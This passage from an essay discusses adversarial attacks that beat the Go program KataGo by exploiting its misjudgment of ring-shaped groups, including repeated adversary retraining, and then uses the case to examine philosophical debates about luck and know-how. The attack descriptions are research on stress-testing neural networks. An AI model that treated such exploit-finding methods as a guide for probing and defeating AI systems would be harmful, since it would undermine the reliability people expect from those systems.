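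At 4,096 visits the fresh adversary won only 4 per cent of its games. A second one, trained from the finished original adversary, won 91 per cent at 512 visits but only 5 per cent at 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo considerably harder to beat when it searched deeply, but had lowered its ordinary strength by about 107 Elo points. The fresh adversaries searched slightly more than KataGo, with 600 visits to its 512, but this does not fully explain their wins at that setting. The first of them still won 13 per cent of its games with no search at all, far more than would be expected from a player of its general ability.

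The successive attacks differ in ways that matter little to human players. In one round the stones inside the ring form a very large group, in others a small one, and the last adversary tends to form a compact diamond. The defence is always to capture the inner stones before the ring runs out of liberties. Tseng and colleagues think that an amateur could do this virtually always, and that someone who knew how to beat one version would almost certainly know how to beat them all. They base this on expert analysis of the positions and report no trial with amateurs, but the analysis is plausible given how few liberties the inner groups have. KataGo, by contrast, had to learn the variants more or less one at a time.

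### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu attributes the failures partly to convolution. Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can combine information from any parts of the board within a single layer. *Beyond the Board* gives this as the reason to expect such a network to handle large rings better. The new program learned entirely from its own games, with no access to KataGo's.

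The vision transformer became a strong player, though it learned more slowly than a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues estimated that by January 2024 it was about as good as the best humans when it had 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it won two of three games against professionals. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* describes these games move by move.

The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against the new program at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at that setting, and found this the easiest of his wins against the new networks. In a separate test, the researchers constructed a ring position that Black is winning on a small 11-by-11 board. With 512 visits, the program gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When the researchers exchanged one stone to break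 the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent, which is about right. With 2,048 visits, the program also judged the ring position correctly.

So convolution is not necessary for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues go further and say they have disproved the hypothesis that convolutional networks are to blame. This is fair if the hypothesis is that convolution alone causes the weakness. But Wu's hypothesis also included a shortage of examples, and he said he had "genuinely no idea" whether a transformer would do better. A transformer can compare distant stones directly, but it still has to learn which comparisons to make, and self-play gives it no more rings to learn from than KataGo had. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent that misjudges rings in the same way, so neither side exploits the other's mistakes.

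Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem, since theirs had only 16 layers. The small-board result is some evidence against this, because a ring on an 11 by 11 board should not need many layers. More training of the same kind did not help. The program became vulnerable early on, and its vulnerability increased as it grew stronger.

### A gap or a missing concept

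The transformer had another weakness. It lost one of its games against professionals after going wrong in the "flying dagger", a notoriously complicated opening sequence in one corner of the board. Early versions of KataGo had the same fault, and the developers corrected it by adding positions from the sequence to the training, which the transformer's training did not include. The correction worked as one would expect if the fault came from a gap in the program's experience.

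A player who understood what a liberty is could apply that understanding to a ring of stones of any size, anywhere on the board, with anything inside it. KataGo's networks learned to handle the rings they trained on, but then lost to other rings that people regard as the same problem. This suggests that the networks learned exceptions to their faulty rule instead of replacing it with a correct one.

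Some of what KataGo learned from one set of rings did carry over to others. In the nine-round experiment, it also improved against an adversary from outside the experiment, which Tseng and colleagues had refitted to the December 2023 network. The improvement levelled off after the first four rounds, and that adversary won only 5 per cent of its games against the final version. The carry-over was limited in the opposite direction. The last adversary of the nine rounds won 36 per cent of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits without having trained against it. A new defeat does not by itself show that KataGo had learned nothing general, because an adversary's training is a search for whatever errors remain, and it will find one even if the program now judges most rings correctly.

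On balance, the results suggest a faulty general rule rather than a single gap, though training can partly repair that rule. They fit Wu's account of liberties well but do not establish it in detail. He may be right about the kind of mistake even if the networks do not literally pass totals from stone to stone.

### Networks since May 2024

All these results concern networks from 2022 to May 2024. The last of these was soon no longer KataGo's strongest, because the project began releasing larger networks that same month. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks because their modified software could not yet run them. In April 2026, KataGo's training website announced another large network, which it described as very strong. There seems to be no published test of the cyclic attack on these later networks. They may evaluate rings better than the May 2024 network did, but strength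 in ordinary play is not evidence that they do. The older networks also looked safe until someone trained a new adversary against them.

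## Does luck in learning destroy know-how?

KataGo taught itself a way of judging groups that works in almost every game but fails on large rings. Someone might say that it was lucky to learn a method that works so often, and that this luck keeps it from knowing how to play. Philosophers have argued since 2001 over a similar question about people, which is whether someone who learns the right way to do something by sheer luck knows how to do it.

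The question matters most to intellectualists, because most philosophers think that the luck in Gettier cases destroys factual knowledge. Stanley accepts that if know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, the two should share their properties, including this one. His opponents can therefore argue as follows:

1. If know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, any luck that destroys factual knowledge also destroys know-how.
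2. The luck in Gettier cases destroys factual knowledge.
3. The luck in Gettier cases does not always destroy know-how.
4. So know-how is not a kind of factual knowledge.

Most of the debate concerns the third premise.

### Bob and the flight simulator

Stanley and Williamson rejected that premise with an example. Bob is learning to fly in a simulator. His instructor, Henry, is a malicious impostor who plans to teach him badly and has fitted the controls with a device that makes them respond at random. By chance, the simulator responds correctly throughout. Henry is also so incompetent that he gives the advice a proper instructor would. Bob passes the course easily, though he has not yet flown a real plane. According to Stanley and Williamson, Bob's belief about how to fly is both true and justified, yet in one good sense he still lacks the know-how.

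Ted Poston replied in 2009 that, in a good sense, Bob does know how to fly. Carter and Pritchard report in *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Luck* that Poston points out Bob would fly as well as people who had taken a regular course, and could explain just as well what to do in various situations.

Poston also argued that there can be no Gettier cases for know-how. According to the blog post *No Gettier Cases for Know How* (2012), his first premise is that a person in such a case would have to do the thing intelligently and successfully. His second premise is that anyone who can do a thing intelligently and successfully knows how to do it. It follows that the person in any supposed Gettier case does know how to do the thing.

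The first premise is reasonable. In an ordinary Gettier case the belief is true and justified, so only luck can explain why it is not knowledge. In action, success corresponds to truth and intelligence corresponds to justification. If Bob flew badly or stupidly, he would lack know-how for a reason unrelated to luck.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "intelligently" means. If acting intelligently requires knowing how to do what you are doing, the premise is true, but Stanley will deny that Bob flies intelligently. If it means something weaker, such as responding sensibly to events, Stanley can agree that Bob flies intelligently and still deny that he knows how. So the argument gives Stanley no new reason to change his mind about Bob. The blogger thinks it obvious that Gettier cases arise only when we ascribe factual knowledge, but intellectualists think that saying someone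 knows how to fly does ascribe factual knowledge.

### Charlie and the light bulb

Cath's *Knowing How Without Knowing That* argues more carefully from a similar case. Charlie wants to change a light bulb, but he has never seen the end of a bulb or the inside of a fitting. He looks it up in a guide to everyday jobs, which its disgruntled author deliberately filled with false instructions. In a single copy, a computer error at the printer's replaced the entry on light bulbs with random text that happened to give clear and correct instructions. Charlie has that copy, and he reads the instructions and understands them perfectly.

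Cath claims that Charlie now knows how to change a light bulb but does not know that the way described in the book is a way to change one, because Charlie's belief is true only by accident. If both claims are correct, Charlie has the know-how without the factual knowledge that intellectualists identify with it.

The editors of the volume in which Cath's paper appeared suggested that Charlie might picture the procedure and see for himself that it would work. Cath replies that Charlie is ignorant of bulbs and fittings, so he could at most work out that the procedure would work *if* they have the shapes described. His only reason to think they do is the same unreliable book.

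Cath needs only one case in which someone has know-how without the relevant factual knowledge, and he can allow that luck destroys know-how in other cases. He also points out that Poston's conclusion, that luck never destroys know-how, would not refute intellectualism, because lucky learners might always have the relevant factual knowledge as well. Stanley and Williamson had themselves doubted that every kind of factual knowledge is open to Gettier cases.

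To support his verdict, Cath compares Bob with Joe, who took the same course on a working simulator with an honest instructor. The two men received the same advice and feedback and can now do the same things. Cath asks on what grounds we could say that only Joe knows how to fly.

An intellectualist can answer that the person with the stopped clock has the same belief and apparent evidence as someone with a working one, yet does not know the time. This answer still holds even though Bob will fly well for years, whereas the stopped clock will soon mislead. Someone who learns the name of a capital city from a lucky misprint may be right for life, but on the usual view the misprint did not give them knowledge. The comparison with Joe makes Cath's verdict attractive, but a firm intellectualist can resist it.

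### Flying intentionally

Cath's stronger argument is that Stanley and Williamson's verdict on Bob conflicts with something else they believe. These three claims cannot all be true:

- Anyone who has the ability to do a thing intentionally knows how to do it.
- Bob has the ability to fly intentionally.
- Bob does not know how to fly.

Stanley and Williamson accept the first and the third, so they would have to deny the second, which is difficult. Cath (2014) argues in *Revisionary Intellectualism and Gettier* that people who act intentionally guide what they are doing, which involves adjusting to obstacles and moving on to the next stage at the right time. Bob would do both just as well as Joe.

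Stanley later granted that Bob can fly intentionally and gave up the first claim instead. He relied on an example from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, in which a man has to defuse a bomb but has no idea which wire to cut. The man cuts the red one in desperation, and the timer stops. Setiya thinks the man defused the bomb intentionally without knowing how to, because he did it by cutting the red wire, which he did know how to do. On Stanley's view, Bob likewise flies intentionally by doing other things he knows how to do.

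Cath objects first that many philosophers of action would say the man did not defuse the bomb intentionally, since he chose the right wire by luck. Cath also objects that Bob's situation is quite different, because Bob has a justified and true belief about what will work, whereas the man thinks only that cutting the red wire might work. The second objection seems right, since Bob could land plane after plane, while the man would have to guess again if given another bomb. Stanley needs a reason to treat the two cases alike other than the wish to save intellectualism, and Cath finds none in his reply.

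### Knowing where to buy a light bulb

Stanley's best-known reply to the light bulb case is that Cath's reasoning would prove too much. Suppose Charlie wants to know where to buy light bulbs in Syracuse. He consults a guide whose author deliberately gave false directions to the city's shops. In Charlie's copy, a printing error happened to replace the false directions to a light bulb shop with correct ones. According to Stanley, we are just as inclined to say that Charlie now knows where to buy light bulbs as we were to say that he knew how to change one.

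But knowing where to buy light bulbs seems to be factual knowledge. On the account of language that Stanley defends, someone who knows where, when or why something happens knows a fact that answers that question. If luck destroys factual knowledge, Charlie does not know where the shop is, even though it is natural to say that he does. Our inclination to say that he knows *how* to change a bulb may then mislead us just as much.

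Cath's supporters could deny that knowing where is factual knowledge, but then they have to argue against a well-developed theory of how "knows where" sentences work. Or they could accept that factual knowledge survives Gettier luck, which most epistemologists reject. *No Gettier Cases for Know How* takes the first option for some cases of knowing *when*, arguing that these are really know-how. This is plausible for knowing when to brake on a bend, where the knowledge shows in the driving, but much less so for knowing where a shop is.

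Stanley's reply weakens the intuition Cath relies on, but it does not prove that Charlie lacks know-how. In both stories, Charlie ends up with information he can use. People may say that he knows because he can now change the bulb or find the shop, without considering how he got the information. If so, their verdicts are poor evidence about luck in either case. Stanley's reply does not affect the argument from intentional action, because that argument does not depend on whether we are inclined to say that Charlie knows.

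### One sound manual on a shelf of fakes

Carter and Pritchard think both sides have overlooked a difference between two kinds of luck. They illustrate it with two people who look into a field and correctly believe that there is a sheep in it. The first is looking at a big hairy dog that resembles a sheep, while a real sheep is hidden behind it. This is intervening luck, which breaks the link between a person's competent performance and its success. The second is looking at a real sheep surrounded by convincing imitations that would have fooled her. This is environmental luck, where a person succeeds in the normal way but could easily have failed. Both beliefs are unsafe, so Carter and Pritchard say that neither is knowledge.

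The light bulb case involves intervening luck, since Charlie's guide would have been worthless but for a coincidence at the printer's. Carter and Pritchard change the story so that Charlie happens to take the only reliable guide from a shelf of fakes with false instructions. They think it very clear that he knows how to change a light bulb in this version. In Cath's original, they agree with Stanley that he doesn't, even though he is able to change one, because they hold that know-how requires more than ability. Elsewhere they explain the difference by treating know-how as an achievement, a success due mainly to a person's own ability.

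Carter and Pritchard hold that know-how survives environmental luck but not intervening luck, whereas factual knowledge survives neither. This still counts against the view that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. It is also meant to avoid Stanley's objection about the shop. Suppose that Charlie chose the one reliable shop guide from a shelf of fakes. They think it far from obvious that he then knows *where* to buy light bulbs, so they could accept that he knows *how* to change one without having to accept that he knows where to buy one.

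Carter and Pritchard defend the claim by comparing know-how with understanding. Campbell comes home to find his house burned down, and someone dressed as a fire officer tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. If the speaker is on the way to a fancy dress party and made up an explanation that happens to be right, Campbell neither knows the cause nor understands why the house burned down. If the speaker is a real fire officer in a crowd of partygoers in costume, Carter and Pritchard say that Campbell understands why it burned down but does not know that the wiring caused it. If they are right, know-how would not be the only state compatible with environmental luck.

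They test these verdicts by asking what Charlie would think of his past self if he learned the truth. If he learned that the other guides were fakes, he would surely not conclude that he had never known how to change a bulb. If he learned that his own guide was a fake with one entry that was correct by luck, he would conclude that he had merely stumbled on the right method. And if he learned that some of the shop guides on the shelf had been fakes, he would be less inclined to say that he had known where to go.

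This "past self" test is weaker than it looks, because we can only decide what Charlie would think by asking what we think about the case. Cath and Poston would presumably imagine him saying that he knew how all along and was amazed at how he had learned it. Hindsight may also affect the answer, since by the time Charlie discovers the fakes he may have changed several bulbs and so have excellent evidence that the instructions work. A fairer test would specify that he has not yet tried them.

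The shop version has another problem. Carter and Pritchard say that Charlie would credit his past self with know-how because he has also discovered that his manual was authoritative. But in the shop version he discovers that his guide was authoritative too, so they need to explain why this discovery should matter for knowing how and not for knowing where. They say only that it is "not at all clear" that he would credit himself with having known where to go.

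*Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck* (Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd, 2019) discusses a different difficulty, raised by Pavese. It sounds odd to say that, thanks to the manual, Charlie knows how to fix the light but does not know that he can fix it by following the manual. Carter and colleagues attribute the oddness to the words "thanks to the manual". They think it sounds better to say that Charlie knows how to fix the light but, because he happened to take the book from a shelf of fakes, does not know that its directions are true. It does, but partly because the sentence now includes a philosopher's reason for denying that he knows this.

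All the manual cases also assume that people can learn how to do something by taking another person's word for it. In *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, Peet lists Poston, Carter and Pritchard among the philosophers who doubt this. If they are right, Charlie may lack know-how for a reason unrelated to luck. Peet disagrees and argues that someone can gain know-how simply by accepting what a speaker tells them. Changing a light bulb is a good candidate for such learning because it requires so little practice. Bob's case avoids the problem because he practised in the simulator.

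### Luck before and after the lesson

Cath later doubted that his light bulb case refutes intellectualism. In his 2014 paper, he still holds that Charlie knows how to change a bulb, but he suggests that Charlie also knows the relevant fact. This suggestion requires giving up the second premise of the argument at the start of this section, at least for knowledge of ways to act. Cath calls the resulting view revisionary intellectualism.

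He had objected to this move himself in an earlier paper, arguing that intellectualists cannot simply exempt know-how from the usual rule about luck, since nothing about facts of the form "this is a way for me to do it" seems to make them special. His answer in 2014 is that know-how has the special role of guiding action. Bad luck in the source of a belief may make the belief a poor candidate for ordinary knowledge, but it can still guide action well.

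Cath then distinguishes upstream from downstream luck. Upstream luck is luck in acquiring a true belief about how to do something. Downstream luck is luck the person needs to succeed when acting on that belief.

Cath illustrates downstream luck with a case from the philosopher John Gibbons. Harry wants to set off a bomb by pressing a button on a remote control. A government satellite intercepts his signal and sends his intended victim a warning, which happens to be on a frequency that sets off the bomb. Cath adds that Harry's transmitter is faulty and would not have worked in normal circumstances. Harry correctly believes that pressing the button will set off the bomb, but he does not know how to set it off. Charlie needed luck only to find his instructions, while Harry needs an extraordinary coincidence after he presses the button.

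On the analysis that Cath proposes, a person knows how to do something in given circumstances if and only if

- there is a way of doing it that the person truly believes to be a way for them to do it, and
- this belief can reliably guide them in doing it successfully and intentionally in those circumstances.

The way of doing the task must not be one that could easily have failed to work. But the method of learning it need not be safe, so Charlie can know how to do it even if he could easily have picked up false instructions.

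This explains Charlie and Harry better than a general rule that luck always or never destroys know-how. However, it fits badly with another of Cath's own examples. A clown teaches Jodie to juggle on Saturday. Jodie sometimes has false memories, and on Sunday an almost infallible detector wrongly identifies her memory of the lesson as false. She therefore stops believing that the way she learned is a way to juggle. Cath said in his first paper that she still knows how to juggle, but the new analysis requires a belief she no longer has.

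Cath prefers to say that being disposed to guide an action in the right way is enough for having the relevant belief. Jodie would then still believe that this is a way to juggle, although she has considered the question and concluded that it is not. Without some such account of belief, the analysis can accommodate Charlie's case but not Jodie's. Many intellectualists will in any case be reluctant to change their theory of factual knowledge because of a few examples. But Pavese, who is an intellectualist herself, counts the argument from luck among the most persuasive arguments against intellectualism.

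KataGo's training involved little upstream luck of the sort Bob and Charlie had. Other programs that learned through self-play also became very strong and also had trouble with rings, so neither the strength nor the weakness was a fluke of one training run. Even someone who agrees with Stanley about Bob therefore has no good reason here to deny that KataGo knows how to play. If luck counts against KataGo's know-how, it must be downstream luck, in the games themselves.

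### Asking philosophers and non-philosophers

Much of this debate depends on what it is natural to say about Bob and Charlie, and philosophers disagree about that. Carter and colleagues therefore asked a larger group, recruiting non-philosophers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and philosophers through philosophy blogs. Of 582 participants, they excluded 134 who failed comprehension questions or did not finish, leaving 448.

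Each participant read one of eight short stories. Four were about know-how and four about understanding why something had happened, and half of each set involved luck. In one know-how story, Charlie takes the only genuine manual from a library shelf of fakes. In the version without luck, every manual on the shelf is reliable. In the other pair of know-how stories, Kenneth asks someone in an "expert" jacket at a kite club how to build a kite. In the lucky version, everyone else wearing such a jacket is an impostor on the way to a fancy dress party.

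Participants rated how much they agreed that Charlie or Kenneth knew how to do the task, and then how much they agreed that he knew that the method he had learned was a way to do it. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for the two know-how stories combined.

| Participants' philosophical training | Know-how, no luck | Know-how, luck | Factual knowledge, no luck | Factual knowledge, luck |
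|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a master's degree | 4.89 | 5.56 | 5.87 | 5.78 |
| Master's degree or PhD | 4.16 | 5.20 | 5.85 | 4.40 |

Luck lowered ratings of factual knowledge by almost a point and a half among participants with a graduate degree in philosophy, but hardly affected them among those with less training. Neither group rated know-how lower when luck was present. The trained participants' answers therefore fit Carter and Pritchard's view better than the view that luck affects know-how and factual knowledge alike. However, their average rating of factual knowledge in the lucky stories was still slightly above neutral, so they did not flatly deny it.

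Grouping participants by their self-rated expertise in epistemology gave a similar pattern. Among the 24 who claimed high expertise, the average rating for factual knowledge was 6.47 without luck and 4.56 with it. For know-how, the average was 4.87 without luck and 5.33 with it. These averages come from very few people, divided between the lucky and ordinary versions.

Strangely, luck *raised* ratings of know-how. In the manual story, the average rating across all participants was 4.93 when every manual was reliable and 5.80 when all but one were fake. No theory of know-how predicts that Charlie would know better how to change a bulb because the other manuals were fake. Carter and colleagues suggest that participants may have tried to contrast the two questions because they had to answer both. When nothing was wrong with the manuals, participants may have seen Charlie's knowledge as mainly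 factual and rated his know-how lower in comparison. Carter and colleagues propose a new study in which each person answers only one question. Until someone confirms their explanation, it is risky to rely on small differences in these ratings.

It is also unclear whose judgement should count for more. Trained philosophers may notice a subtle distinction that others miss, or they may be repeating what their teachers told them, that know-how is a kind of ability. Carter and colleagues reply that this lesson alone would not tell anyone how luck affects know-how. That is true, but someone who thinks of know-how as ability can quickly work out that Charlie's luck leaves his ability intact. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed independent way to check whether philosophers' intuitions are more accurate, and that someone should repeat the study.

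### Promotions, lotteries and a stopped clock

Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, obtained very different results. They object that the shelf of fakes may not be a case of knowledge-destroying luck. Philosophers disagree about whether people lack factual knowledge in such cases, and most participants in the 2019 study thought Charlie had it. So they wrote new stories with luck like that in Gettier's own examples and other standard cases.

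In one story, Alvin wants to congratulate the colleague who has been promoted. He believes it is Ed and seems to remember Ed's email address. But Susan got the promotion, and the address is hers, so his two mistakes cancel out and his message reaches the right person. In the version without luck, he correctly believes that Susan got the promotion and remembers her address.

Pavese and colleagues also used a story about Alvin, who wants to lose a lottery because the prize is a cruise. In the lucky version he picks a number at random and loses, and in the other he knows that the draw is rigged and picks a losing number. In a third story, Mary leads a lost group through a desert towards what looks like water to the north. In the lucky version the water is a mirage, but there happens to be a hidden pool in the same direction.

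The last story adapts Russell's stopped-clock example. Silvia, a British spy, must send a radio signal at exactly 4 p.m. She checks a usually reliable clock, sees that it reads four, and sends the signal. In the lucky version, the clock stopped exactly 24 hours earlier.

Participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, each read one version of one story. They rated from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree) whether the character knew the relevant fact, knew how to do the thing and did it intentionally. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average rating without luck and then with it.

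| Story | Participants | Factual knowledge | Know-how | Intentional action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion email and two similar stories | 478 | 33, −14 | 40, 4 | 43, −10 |
| Lottery | 157 | 42, 15 | 39, −7 | 44, 2 |
| Desert | 159 | 9, −26 | 18, −19 | 28, −11 |
| Stopped clock, first wording | 157 | 40, −12 | 44, 40 | 44, 14 |
| Stopped clock, second wording | 158 | 41, −13 | 46, 31 | 46, 12 |

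Luck lowered ratings of factual knowledge and intentional action in every study, and greatly lowered ratings of know-how in the first three. These results count against the claim that people generally find know-how compatible with Gettier luck, as we would expect if the ordinary idea of know-how includes some factual knowledge.

In the first clock study, however, Pavese and colleagues found no clear effect of luck on know-how. They suggest that participants took the statement "Silvia knows how to send the signal at exactly 4pm" to mean that she usually knows how. That would be true even on the day the clock failed, because she is a trained spy and her clock is normally reliable. In a follow-up study, they asked whether Silvia knew how to do it "on Tuesday", at exactly 4 p.m. rather than at some other time, using her device. This time luck lowered the average from 46 to 31. The fall supports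 their explanation, but 31 is still well above neutral, so most participants probably still credited her with know-how.

They also used the results to argue that factual knowledge helps to explain intentional action. A mediation analysis estimates how much of one factor's effect passes through another. In this case, part of luck's effect on ratings of intentional action appeared to pass first through ratings of factual knowledge and then through ratings of know-how. The experimenters varied luck, however, not people's opinions about knowledge. Participants who had already decided that Alvin did not email Susan intentionally might have lowered their ratings of his know-how to match. The analysis is consistent with the proposed explanation but cannot establish which judgement came first. (In an extra experiment with the email story, the researchers asked the questions in random order and found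 the same general pattern.)

The versions of some stories also differ in more than luck. In the lucky email story, Alvin thinks he is writing to Ed, which is a reason to deny that he intentionally wrote to Susan, whatever one thinks about knowledge. In the lottery story, the rigged draw gives Alvin a method for losing that he otherwise lacks. The lucky versions of the lottery, desert and clock stories explicitly call the outcome luck, which may have encouraged participants to give the character less credit.

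### What the surveys are evidence for

Average survey ratings can't settle whether know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, because they measure how people use the words "knows how", and people may use them loosely or wrongly. Carter and colleagues quote J. L. Austin's view that ordinary language may have the first word but not the last. Pavese and colleagues likewise treat their results as support for their own judgements about the stories.

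Surveys can test whether a verdict is as obvious as a philosopher thinks. Poston, Cath, and Carter and Pritchard all appeal to intuition. In the 2023 survey, many people without a theory to defend denied know-how in some cases of luck, while in the 2019 survey people readily ascribed it in others. Together, these results fit the idea that intervening luck does more damage to know-how than environmental luck. The evidence that environmental luck affects factual knowledge but not know-how is weaker, because only the philosophically trained participants clearly made that distinction.

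Neither study used the flight simulator or Cath's original light bulb story. All the lucky stories in the 2019 study involved environmental luck, so it did not test Bob's case. Most of the 2023 stories were about succeeding on one occasion, such as reaching the person who had been promoted or leading one lost group to water. Knowing how to do these things depends heavily on a particular fact about the situation. Mary, for example, could not use what she learned from the mirage to find water anywhere else, whereas Bob could use his training on every flight. To test his case, researchers would have to describe someone who acquires a lasting skill by intervening luck and then uses it reliably, and compare that person with someone who learned the same skill normally.

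The generic reading matters here because "she knows how to fly" and "she knows how to play Go" usually describe what someone can do in general, as "Silvia knows how to send the signal" can. But Silvia's training was sound, so the clock story does not show that know-how survives luck in learning. Participants who still credited her with know-how after one lucky success might judge differently if her entire training had been a fluke.

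## Are the program's ordinary wins due to luck or to ability?

Charlie's light bulb instructions were correct only because of a printing error that had nothing to do with light bulbs. KataGo, by contrast, acquired its habits through self-play, where habits that lose games tend to disappear. When it plays a good move, it does so partly because similar moves have won before.

Those wins all came against copies of KataGo that shared its blind spots. This limited what KataGo could learn, but it does not mean that what it learned is correct only by luck.

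Chance may have more to do with which faults a network still has when its developers save a copy. Wang and colleagues tested a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Without search, it lost every game to a program that made random legal moves. The patch against early passing stopped these losses, so the network had presumably been passing too soon. The later network they attacked was much less vulnerable to random play. Someone who downloaded the earlier network was unlucky to get a fault that further training reduced. Such bad luck explains losses but gives no reason to think the wins were lucky.

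### A stopped clock or an overloaded scale

A method with a sound history can still give a right answer by coincidence. If a well-made clock has stopped at 9:12, someone who looks at it at 9:12 gets the right time, but they would have read 9:12 at any other time too.

KataGo's judgement of an ordinary group depends on the group. If Wu is right that the network adds up liberties by passing totals from stone to stone, the result is correct for any group that branches without closing into a large ring, including groups that have never appeared in a game, and it changes as the group gains or loses liberties. Even if Wu is wrong about the details, his edited positions showed that KataGo stops misjudging a ring-shaped group once the ring is broken. So there is a real regularity behind KataGo's right answers, and it covers nearly all the groups that arise in ordinary play.

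A better comparison is a kitchen scale that is accurate up to five kilograms and gives wrong readings above that. A cook who weighs a bag of flour on it is not lucky to get the right weight, even though she would get a wrong one for a large pumpkin. But unlike a careful cook, who can look up the scale's limit, KataGo keeps giving confident estimates when it is far outside its own.

Sometimes KataGo judges a position correctly but would misjudge a very similar one. In the pairs of positions that Wang and colleagues compared, moving or recolouring a stone or two completed a ring and drastically changed KataGo's evaluation. Suppose a nearly complete ring arises in a game and KataGo judges it correctly. If the opponent could easily have completed the ring on the previous move, KataGo could easily have been wrong, so its correct judgement was unsafe.

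Most positions in ordinary games are not like this. Safety concerns what could easily have happened, so even a ring position that differs from the actual position by a single stone is a nearby possibility only if the game could easily have led to it.

### Which games could easily have been lost?

Whether a win at Go is safe depends on which method we hold fixed and which possibilities we count as nearby.

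The method here is the frozen network that Wang and colleagues attacked, with 4,096 visits per move and the same rules. The nearby possibilities are the other games it could easily have played at that time, either against the same opponent making different moves or against a different opponent. Each possible opponent knows what they actually knew about Go at the time.

KataGo uses the same network to evaluate branching groups and rings, and nothing in the network checks for a ring before relying on the result. Describing its method more narrowly, as "judging groups that contain no large ring", therefore merely leaves out the failures. A defender of KataGo might prefer this description because KataGo would hardly ever fail by that method, and its wins would be safe however many opponents knew the attack. A human player could fairly claim the narrower method if they noticed rings and counted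 them separately, but KataGo does not do this.

A KataGo win against a strong amateur on a public server in October 2022 was weakly safe, because KataGo would have won the overwhelming majority of nearby games. KataGo had been available since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they did. Opponents could have won by building a ring, since the moves were legal and not especially hard to play, but they didn't know to do this, and discovering the weakness had taken a large amount of computing. A large ring could also have formed by chance, but Wu thinks this is very rare.

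The program's ordinary wins were probably not strongly safe, because strong safety requires a win in *every* nearby game. That standard is too strict for a game as difficult as Go. A human champion playing a much weaker opponent might overlook something and lose once in a thousand games, but we would not call the other 999 wins lucky.

### The same program before and after publication

The first version of Wang and colleagues' paper appeared in November 2022. Over the following months, the cyclic attack became something human players could learn. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post, describes how its writer initially made the mistaken assumptions that the adversary was a strong general player and that no human could copy what it did.

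Newer versions of KataGo have since trained on ring positions, but the network that Wang and colleagues attacked is a fixed file. It would choose its moves today the same way it did in October 2022.

Suppose this old network plays on the same public server a year later and beats an amateur who has never heard of the attack. The game could match one from 2022 move for move, but the next person in the queue might now know how to build a ring. If enough possible opponents know the attack and would use it, KataGo would lose many of the nearby games, so its win is no longer safe.

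If knowing how to play Go required safe wins, this network would have known how to play in October 2022 and then gradually lost that knowledge without itself changing. It would regain the knowledge if people forgot the attack, or if it moved to a server where nobody knew about the attack.

Some epistemologists accept a similar consequence for knowledge of facts. If Carter and Pritchard are right that the woman who sees a real sheep among imitations doesn't know it is there, then a prankster could prevent her from knowing by filling the field with imitations before she arrives, without affecting her eyesight or the sheep. These epistemologists might say that the consequence for KataGo is no stranger than this one.

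It is harder to accept for know-how. Imagine a tennis player who has always struggled to return one kind of high-bouncing serve, which hardly anyone uses. A rival publishes an article about this weakness, and she starts losing. Her chances of winning have fallen, but it would be odd to say that the article made her stop knowing how to play tennis. People might reasonably conclude that she never knew how to return that serve.

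Carter and Pritchard's "past self" test gives the same result when we apply it to an observer of KataGo. Someone who said in October 2022 that KataGo knew how to play might withdraw the claim or stand by it after learning of the attack. Neither reaction suggests that the claim was true in October and became false later. The test is a weak guide to whether KataGo ever knew how to play, but here we need it only to compare two dates.

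Intellectualists do not have to accept the awkward consequence either, even if they think that all factual knowledge must be safe. On their view, knowing how to play requires a safe *belief* about a way of playing. A player might safely believe that a way of playing usually wins, and still win a particular game that they could easily have lost. Publication would affect the player's knowledge only if it made the belief false or unsafe, which depends on what the player believes about opponents.

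### Success because of ability

Carter and Pritchard, in *Knowledge-How and Cognitive Achievement*, offer an account on which know-how does not depend on safety. An achievement, in their sense, is a success that comes about because of the person's ability. Even raising a hand can count. But someone can have the ability and succeed without the success being an achievement. Suppose an archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back onto the target. This is not an achievement, because the arrow hit the target due to the wind and not the archer's skill.

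In Carter and Pritchard's second example, the archer fires during a brief calm. Freak gusts could easily have ruined the shot, so she was lucky that the air was still. But she hit the target because she shot well, so they count the hit as an achievement.

They apply the same idea to know-how, and propose two connected claims:

- If a person succeeds in doing something because of their ability to do it, they know how to do it.
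- If a person knows how to do something, they are in a position to succeed in doing it because of their ability.

These claims revise Poston's view that anyone who can do something intelligently and successfully knows how to do it. Carter and Pritchard imagine Sally, who always stays on her bicycle, but only because a kindly demon holds it up. They say Sally does not know how to ride. Giving her some ability would not change this if the demon still always held the bicycle up.

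The account is also stricter than it looks. Suppose Charlie learns how to change a bulb from a reliable source and tells his young son, who simply trusts him. Carter and Pritchard say that the son can change a bulb but does not know how to, because his success is due mainly to his father. Many people will find it hard to believe that a child who has just changed a bulb does not know how to do it. But KataGo would pass even this test, because it developed its habits through its own games rather than from anyone's testimony.

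Neither Carter nor Pritchard discusses Go programs, but their account fairly clearly implies that KataGo's ordinary wins are achievements and that it knows how to win ordinary games, assuming a program can have the relevant kind of ability at all. In an ordinary game, KataGo wins because it chooses better moves than its opponent. Nothing intervenes between its play and the result in the way the wind intervened between the archer's shot and the target. The opponent's ignorance of the attack is more like the calm air. It could have been otherwise, and KataGo benefits from it, but KataGo's own moves still win the game.

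These wins aren't lucky just because they depend on the ignorance of KataGo's opponents. Any player who wins from a losing position needs the opponent to miss something, and if that made a win lucky, few human champions could take credit for their wins.

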